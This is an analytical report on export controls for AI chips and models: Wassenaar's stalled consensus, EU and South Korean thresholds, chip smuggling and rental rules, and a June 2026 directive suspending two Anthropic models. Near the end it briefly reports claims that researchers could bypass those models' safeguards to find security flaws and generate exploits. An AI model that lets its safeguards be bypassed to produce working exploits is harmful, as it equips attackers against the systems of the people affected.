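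The members met again in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. Besides the changes to lasers and sensors, they revised entries on seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and stopped controlling certain underwater cameras and lights. They also updated their advice on how companies should organise compliance and reviewed pending membership applications. The Arrangement's public account of the meeting does not mention quantum computers, chips or AI. The next plenary was due in December 2026, the Arrangement's 30th anniversary year, with South Korea in the chair. No statement on its outcome appears to have come out by 4 December 2026.

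Much of what Wassenaar members can still agree on is relaxing old controls. In the latest round of changes from the international regimes, the general power limit for one class of industrial lasers rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the limit for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. In the same period, the Australia Group, a separate regime for chemical and biological items, tightened a control. It had controlled automated machines that build DNA chains of more than 1,500 bases, and it lowered that threshold to 500. The Australia Group also decides by consensus, but Russia is not a member. Consensus can evidently produce new controls when the members want the same thing.

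### Controls outside the consensus

In January 2024 American and EU officials began discussing a "Wassenaar minus one", which could mean either expelling Russia or carrying on without it. They have carried on without it, and have not founded a new organisation. During 2024 governments including those of France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway introduced or expanded national controls, mostly on quantum computing and semiconductors. Because each government acted under its own law, Russia could not veto the controls. CSIS quotes the Japanese government as aiming to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement".

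The United States gave other countries a reason to adopt equivalent export controls by offering them easier access to American goods. On 6 September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for exports of certain new technologies to countries with such controls. For example, an American company can send cooling equipment for a quantum computer to Japan without an individual licence if BIS has accepted Japan's control on that item as equivalent. Eleven countries qualified at first (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia). The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them. The scheme depends heavily on American judgement because BIS decides which controls are equivalent. CSIS warns that if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may fall back on applying its own law abroad.

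National controls were an awkward solution inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. If France required a licence for a quantum computer and a neighbouring country did not, a dealer could take the machine across the border and export it from there. EU law provides only a partial remedy, because each government decides whether to use it. The Commission publishes the member states' national lists, most recently in July 2026, and any other member state may then require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

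A common EU entry would close the gap, but the Commission may add items to the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted under the international regimes or treaties, and Russia was blocking those commitments. The Commission proposed a way round this in a white paper of January 2024. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", commitments to control additional items. The Commission treated this as sufficient, although Wassenaar as a whole had not accepted them, so a promise by some of Wassenaar's members can count in EU law as a Wassenaar commitment.

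The resulting entries took effect on 15 November 2025. They cover quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and chips with very high computing performance, among other things. Their numbers are in the 500s, which distinguishes them from entries that all Wassenaar members have approved. *Check your material master* (2026), AEB's guide for exporters, lists electronic components under 3A501 and semiconductor manufacturing under 3B501.

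The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the updated list came into force on 20 November. It extends the controls on chipmaking to machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers, and for several steps of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns. It also removes controls on much of the know-how for building and using quantum computers, though the computers themselves stay on the list. Before such an update takes effect, the European Parliament and the governments in the Council each have at least two months to object. The European Commission's power to make these updates was due to end in September 2026, and its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for extending it by five years.

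For AI chips, the 2025 entries had only the TPP threshold of 6,000. The November update added a lower threshold of 1,600 for data-centre chips with a performance density of 5.92 or more. Both new numbers match BIS's 2023 rule.

South Korea adopted the 6,000 threshold on 1 September 2026, while it chaired Wassenaar's plenary. Its previous entry had covered only chips that also exchanged data above a certain rate, the same loophole that BIS had closed in 2023. Korea has no density test. The law firm Yulchon's briefing *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes the changes to decisions by the international regimes. But the Korean chip entry, 3A501, has the same number and threshold as the EU's, so it probably comes from the same side agreement.

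The three sets of thresholds give different answers for some data-centre chips:

| Data-centre chip | United States | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100: TPP about 15,800, density 19.4 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| TPP 5,000, density 7 | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| TPP 5,000, density 5 | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| TPP 2,000, density 7 | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
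| Nvidia H20: TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All three governments list the most powerful chips, but they differ on mid-range ones. A Korean manufacturer could export the chip in the second row without a licence under this entry, although American law might still apply through the foreign direct product rule. Multinational companies have to classify the same product separately in each place. Before the EU acted, the Confederation of Finnish Industries was already complaining of "unilateral, non-harmonized decisions".

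### A common standard or an obsolete regime?

The Arrangement's defenders point to its control lists, which Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, called "not only a global standard but a public good". Molnár heads Wassenaar's secretariat, so his praise is unsurprising, but it has independent support. CSIS reports that non-members Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have similar controls, and that many countries rely on Wassenaar's dual-use lists in their own law. The secretariat also holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the group.

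A shared list has practical value even when governments use it differently. A laser manufacturer in Munich and a customs officer in Singapore can work from the same definition, and neither government has to employ experts to write its own. The states that have bypassed the veto still depend on the shared list. The EU, for example, put its 500-series entries into the categories it shares with Wassenaar, alongside definitions and notes taken mostly from Wassenaar. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle any of the existing regimes.

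The argument that the regime is obsolete rests on gaps in its lists. Wassenaar has no agreed entry based on total processing performance (TPP). Its lists cover powerful computers but rate them by "adjusted peak performance", which the EU regulation defines as a rate of operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientists need that precision to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so a manufacturer can lower a chip's rating by cutting its 64-bit speed without making it any worse for AI. A government that copied only the consensus list would therefore have poor control over AI supercomputers, even though it would control those used for physics.

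Enforcement is also weak outside the group. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Neither better control lists nor removing Russia would solve this. China's absence also limits the arrangement, and no change to the voting rules would fix that.

Wassenaar still works reasonably well as a shared control list for technologies that change slowly and that its members no longer dispute, but it has largely stopped working as a way to agree on new chip controls. Governments now copy one another's rules instead. The EU took three years to adopt density and TPP thresholds that BIS had published in 2023, which is hardly faster than the Wassenaar process that critics call slow, though it did produce a result. The copying is likely to continue. Norway, which belongs to Wassenaar but not to the EU, keeps its own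 list aligned with the EU's. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) expects Norway to adopt the November update as well, which would extend the new chip controls to another Wassenaar member without a vote in Vienna.

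## Do chip controls limit who can train advanced AI?

American controls on AI chips have been in force for four years. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones and train weaker models, as we would expect if the controls work, but the gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in model capability.

### A handful of suppliers

Governments chose to control chips partly because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the others used outside China. All four rely on outside factories, mainly those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Only Samsung and Intel have factories nearly as advanced. Training chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in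 the United States make nearly all of it.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best of the older machines use light of 193 nanometres, which is too coarse to print the finest patterns in one pass. The Dutch government licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018 but did not renew the licence in 2019, after American pressure, as Reuters reported in January 2020. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore prints its finest layers in several passes on older machines. The extra passes take longer, and each has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so more of the chips come out faulty.

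Chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML, and building a rival supplier takes many years. By contrast, when the US government tried to control encryption, foreign buyers had hundreds of alternatives from 35 countries.

The United States began to use this leverage in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of Nvidia's best chips and of the machines for making comparable ones. A year later it tightened the chip thresholds and extended the controls to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), to stop buyers routing chips through them. It added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, which left the company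 with a $5.5 billion loss on stock meant for that market, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It let H20 sales resume in the summer, opened a route for sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, and restricted the renting of chips abroad in November.

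### Fifty times the compute, eight months' lead

Developers seldom publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the training program performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and only those weights count toward the number of operations.

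DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the figures needed for this formula. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its flagship V4 Pro, released in April 2026, used 49 billion weights per token and more than 32 trillion tokens, or at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, roughly 50 times as much as V4 Pro, though Grok 4 was released nine months earlier, in July 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so V4 Pro appears to have used about half the compute of an American model three years older.

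This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Grok 4's total includes a lot of trial-and-error training after the initial phase, but the formula leaves out such training for DeepSeek. Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publish less about their largest models and may have used more compute to train them. American companies also spend more on data centres, so they would probably lead even without controls. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

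The models themselves are much closer together. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index, then measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The US government's AI evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones on 19 tests. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

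CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, so it has some interest in finding an American lead, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, cited outside data showing a gap of four to eight months between open-weight and closed models. This is still a useful check on the gap between Chinese and American models, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

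A lag of eight months is surprisingly short given the difference in compute. Epoch has found that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, and at that rate a 50-fold difference amounts to about two and a half years of growth. Chinese developers close much of the gap with more efficient methods, both their own and those from published research. They can also train on the answers of American models, which saves them some of the work of discovering how to produce such answers. The real lag may also be longer than tests suggest, because tests may miss weaknesses that show up in longer or less familiar work. Whatever the balance of these explanations, the controls have limited Chinese developers' compute far more than their models' capabilities.

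China's own factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia sells millions. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's expected output was 5 per cent of Nvidia's for that year. He expected the share to drop to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's output and the performance of its chips were growing faster. McGuire worked on export controls in the Biden White House and wants to keep them, and his figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. But Huawei would have to make many times more computing power than he forecasts to come close to Nvidia.

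Even Huawei's past output depended a good deal on dies obtained by getting around the controls. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, after Huawei ordered them through other companies. Each Huawei 910C chip uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips before losses in assembly, or about five times the most Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

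### Smugglers and Megaspeed

A smuggler usually needs a company in a country where the chips are easier to buy. The company orders servers from a distributor, declares that it will use them itself, and ships them on to China under a false description. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade can observe so little of it.

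If the 140,000 chips were as fast as H100s, a developer with all of them in one data centre could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, as much as Grok 4's training used. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and a few hundred chips in each of several hundred server rooms are little use for one large training run. They can still run finished models or support smaller experiments.

Prosecutors have uncovered only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went there in a few weeks of spring 2025, and that the conspirators set up dummy servers for inspectors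 to find. At around $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, those servers would contain about 13,000 chips, less than a tenth of the central estimate for 2024.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became the best-known suspect. It grew out of an offshore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* drew on a New York Times investigation that put Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia chips at roughly $2 billion. Megaspeed was suspected of either sending the chips on to China or letting Chinese companies use them from abroad. Its assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Associated Press. It took in $294 million in its first year of sales. Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it illicitly shipped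 chips to China, and it has hired an American law firm to count them.

American officials were slow to act in public. BIS opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to a government statement reported by Global News. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of passing information to Beijing. The Associated Press could not confirm the reports, and China denied trying to ensnare him. *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (Qazinform, 2026) reports that Nvidia's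 board reinstated him on 23 November.

That same day BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. More than two years after the investigation began, it is still unclear from public evidence whether Megaspeed smuggled anything.

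McGuire argued that listing Megaspeed would have almost no effect. BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that another foreign direct product rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing matters for those chips because BIS will now refuse Megaspeed's licence applications by default. McGuire's objection holds better for less advanced chips, which that rule does not cover.

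### Renting chips instead of buying them

Megaspeed's business exposed a larger gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. American export rules cover commodities, software and technology. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Malaysia receives none of these. It sends its program and data to the chips over a network and gets the results back. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS was then answering questions about ordinary cloud computing, years before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a language model.

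Chinese companies have made heavy use of rented computing power. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, said on the ChinaTalk podcast (*EMERGENCY EDITION*) that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of this was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. By early 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, considered renting the easiest way around the chip controls (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

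The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved towards restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies without quite doing so. In October 2023 it required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not state whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only rent. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that training AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). A supplier that had reason to believe the work was purely commercial could still go ahead.

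The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, directly restricts renting advanced chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP ratings. As with purchases, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese.

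If a company in Osaka orders 10,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer, the exporter needs a licence for chips going to the company's data centre, because those 800 have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million. This applies even though Japan is an ally and the developer would use only 8 per cent of the capacity. The company could not avoid this by renting 400 chips at each of two sites that work as a single pool, because BIS treats these as linked data centres and adds their capacity together.

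The exporter must also find out who the Osaka company's customers are and obtain evidence of the company's own checks on them, including whether any are under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the company cannot or will not provide this evidence, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that renting to a non-Chinese company also counts if that company is training models for a Chinese one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that existing contracts may not give suppliers and data centres the information they need for these checks.

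These duties continue after delivery. If the Osaka company starts with Japanese customers and takes on the Chinese developer two years later, it must then get permission from BIS. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts capacity used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays, if the exporter reports it.

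A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft would still need a licence under the remote-access control if it planned to rent enough of the chips to Chinese customers. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

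### What 12 million TPP can train

Because TPP already combines speed and bit length, we can convert the threshold into training compute without choosing a particular chip. For 16-bit operations, at 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days (7.776 million seconds):

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

About 750 H100s would provide this speed. Five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, are enough to exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP in their AI safety laws to define a frontier model. That is about 43 times the 90-day total, so a Chinese company that rented just under the threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

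A customer below the threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 750 chips would complete the training in about five months. Such a customer can also adapt an existing model or run one for its users. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

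BIS also announced that the 2023 rule had always covered some rentals. On its reading, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the total compute. A data centre can therefore fall under either control, as these examples with a single Chinese customer show:

| Data centre | H100s rented to the customer | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the compute? |
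|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 10,000 H100s | 800 | Yes, 12.7 million | No |
| Osaka, 1,000 H100s | 600 | No, 9.5 million | Yes |
| Osaka, 10,000 H100s | 700 | No, 11.1 million | No |
| Texas, 10,000 H100s | 6,000 | Outside the control | Outside the control |

Export controls leave a large gap when a Chinese developer rents chips inside the United States. BIS restricts chips that leave the country or move between users abroad, and chips rented in a Texas data centre do neither. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover compute rented from an American facility. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated data centres. Combining them for one training run might make them linked data centres, but the developer could use each set for a different task.

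### Can BIS regulate a service?

The controls on new shipments have a fairly ordinary legal basis. BIS has long made licences depend on what a buyer will do with the goods, and here the forbidden use is renting out too much computing power. Its authority is less clear when a data centre has owned its chips for years and only changes customers. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country. On this view, the chips in Osaka are transferred when the Chinese developer logs in, even though they stay where they are.

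In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), lawyers at the firm WilmerHale doubt that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sufficient authority to restrict remote access. They argue that BIS appears to be regulating a service, which its own guidance had placed outside the rules. They also point out that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence for an existing data centre would lift. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access, which raises doubt about whether it already had that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not.

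BIS's supporters can answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, because a clear statute discourages lawsuits. According to IST, the bill would also cover foreign access to computers inside the United States, which is the gap in the last row of the table. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

BIS's claim about earlier deployments has alarmed companies more, because the agency has invited those that broke the 2023 rule, as it now interprets it, to report themselves. Some signed contracts believing that renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about these deployments "contestable", but they will be hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial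 review of agency action. Many companies will probably apply for a licence or drop their Chinese customers instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies in the administration disagreed over it. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised countermeasures.

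### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of chip controls argue that China can eventually learn to make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, but that American developers can stay ahead while China has less compute. The evidence on training runs and chip output fits this argument. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly eight months, which suggests that the controls have so far gained only modest time at the frontier, though nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them.

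Opponents believe that the controls speed up China's chip industry, which they are meant to hold back. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's were better and most AI software ran on them. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, they began ordering from Huawei and rewriting their software for its chips. Their money and complaints help Huawei improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Nvidia's lost sales plausibly became revenue for its rivals.

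The effect of restricting Nvidia's sales to China depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or production capacity. If Huawei could make more chips than it sells, every restriction on Nvidia would help it expand. If it already sells everything SMIC can produce, extra orders will do little for several years, until China has better chipmaking machines and more memory. McGuire's figures suggest that production is the constraint now. Demand matters more in the long run because it gives investors and officials a reason to pay for new machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the required light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

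China was also trying to make its own chips before the controls, and set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014. IST's working group found that allowing H200 sales in January 2026 helped Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to change Beijing's push for domestic chips. Beijing can approve imports selectively, or require companies to buy Chinese chips alongside American ones. That weakens the argument that selling more chips to China would keep it dependent. The controls may still have strengthened China's push for self-reliance by showing Beijing how quickly Washington can cut off supplies.

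The most useful evidence for deciding between the two arguments would be China's share of world output of AI computing power, counting only chips made in China. If that share is still a few per cent in 2030, the controls will have delayed China by years. If it rises quickly, it would help to know whether Chinese factories advanced faster in controlled technologies than in comparable ones that China could freely import. It would also help to know how Huawei's chips sold when Chinese buyers had easy access to Nvidia's. Unsold stock would suggest that Huawei was limited by demand, and a long waiting list would suggest that it was limited by production.

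The November rule is also a test of whether renting abroad was important to Chinese developers. If it was, their largest training runs should shrink or stall after February 2027, and their models should fall further behind over the following year. If neither happens, they may have found enough chips at home, rented from American data centres, or evaded the rule. To distinguish these explanations, officials would need to know where the models were trained, but Chinese developers do not have to tell them.

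## Can an AI model be put on a control list?

Governments can already control some AI models without adding to Wassenaar's lists. The lists cover software and technology as well as goods, and a trained model could count as software or technology. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI finds that many governments are unsure how to apply the lists' definitions to AI. The definitions fit a model built for one weapon quite well but hardly fit a general-purpose model at all.

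### What the existing definitions catch

If a defence company trains a small model to pick out tanks in the infrared image from a missile's seeker, the model needs a licence. Missiles are on the Munitions List, and software needs a licence if a list entry names it or, more generally, if its developer "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. The company labels its images for this purpose and trains the model to work in the missile, so the model meets the second condition. Brockmann notes that many arms producers build their own data sets in this way. That makes their models easier to classify, because the choice of data shows what the developer intended.

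Wassenaar applies a separate test to technology, which it defines as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". The examples include blueprints, formulae and "models", although that word was in the American version by 1996, long before large language models existed. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that the item could not reach its controlled performance without the technology. Instructions for growing the crystal that gives a listed laser its power would qualify, but a physics textbook would not, even if the laser's engineers used it.

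A general-purpose language model is more like the textbook. An engineer might use it to write guidance code, check the stress on a fin and draft the maintenance manual, but its developer did not design it for missiles, and no controlled performance level depends on it. The intrusion-software entry likewise covers only programs specially designed to generate or direct such software, and a model that can write exploits among many other things is not specially designed for that purpose. Standard learning algorithms are even further from meeting that test, since nearly every model uses them.

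Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, can change whether a model needs a licence. If the defence company fine-tuned a general model on its missile data, it would have "modified" the model for a listed item. The new version would probably need a licence even though the original did not.

A developer can remove even a listed model from export controls by publishing it, because the controls generally exempt software and technology "in the public domain", as well as basic scientific research. Catch-all controls can apply to an unlisted model, but they work best when the exporter knows what its customer is doing, and a company with millions of users rarely knows what each one is doing.

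Officials would also have trouble detecting violations, because weights cross borders over a network, unseen by customs officers. Enforcement therefore has to rely on audits and digital forensics. Brockmann suggests new entries for particularly sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would help exporters classify models and training data. He does not propose listing general-purpose models, and he warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable ones would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

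Governments that worry about general-purpose models have therefore had to invent new tests.

### Entry 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its worldwide licensing of chips, also added model weights to the Commerce Control List. The new entry, 4E091, was in category 4 (computers), part E (technology). It covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Any later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to Mondaq. BIS did not believe any model had yet reached the threshold, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

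An exporter would have needed permission to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have used an exception, which also let them keep the weights in data centres anywhere except China and other embargoed countries if they met security conditions. BIS would have refused permission by default for most other recipients. A foreign direct product rule would have extended the control to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export law.

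Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open one, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explained. Because the rule measured power by training compute, the real threshold was:

threshold for closed weights = 10²⁶ operations, or the training compute of the largest open-weight model if that is higher

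If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been removed from the list. There is little point in guarding weights that are worse than what anyone can download. But a foreign competitor could also have raised the American threshold by publishing a model trained with enough operations. A better model trained more efficiently would not have raised it, so an American company could have needed a licence for weights trained with 10²⁶ operations even if a Chinese developer was giving away a stronger model trained with a fifth as many.

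The entry covered copies of the weights, which most customers never receive. They use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) expressly allowed API access in its conditions for approved foreign data centres. A customer in a country that could not get the weights could therefore still use the model.

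The same conditions tried to stop the weights from leaking through these connections. If an interface could send out data fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the data centre had to restrict it to a narrow API and secure it against extraction. For a model whose weights take up two terabytes, the limit works out as:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a service would have exceeded this rate by producing more than about 32,000 tokens a second, which a popular chatbot can easily do.

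However, the conditions did not restrict "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American company would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused, to send its weights to a bank in Mumbai, but it could have published the same weights online, where anyone could download them, including users in Beijing, without a licence.

BIS never enforced 4E091, so nobody knows how well the entry would have worked on real exports. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it would not apply the Diffusion Rule. Many lawyers treated the rule as gone, but the text stayed in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to review the announcement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the press release was itself a rule and that the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress, according to the National Law Review.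 BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access to chips that WilmerHale analysed.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the administration moved to control two AI models, after telling companies for more than a year to ignore the only control list entry for model weights. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. The directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including people in the United States and its own staff.

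Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. According to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards. Bypassing them might have let users find unknown security flaws and generate working exploits.

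Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow BIS to send an "is-informed" letter when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Military-intelligence use was a reasonable worry for a model that can find security flaws, but this second power is limited to particular countries, and the letter also covered Canadians.

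It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Toronto types a question and reads the answer. Tech Policy Press points out that export controls were traditionally designed for items that move from one jurisdiction to another, while models like these usually stay on American servers. BIS had long advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

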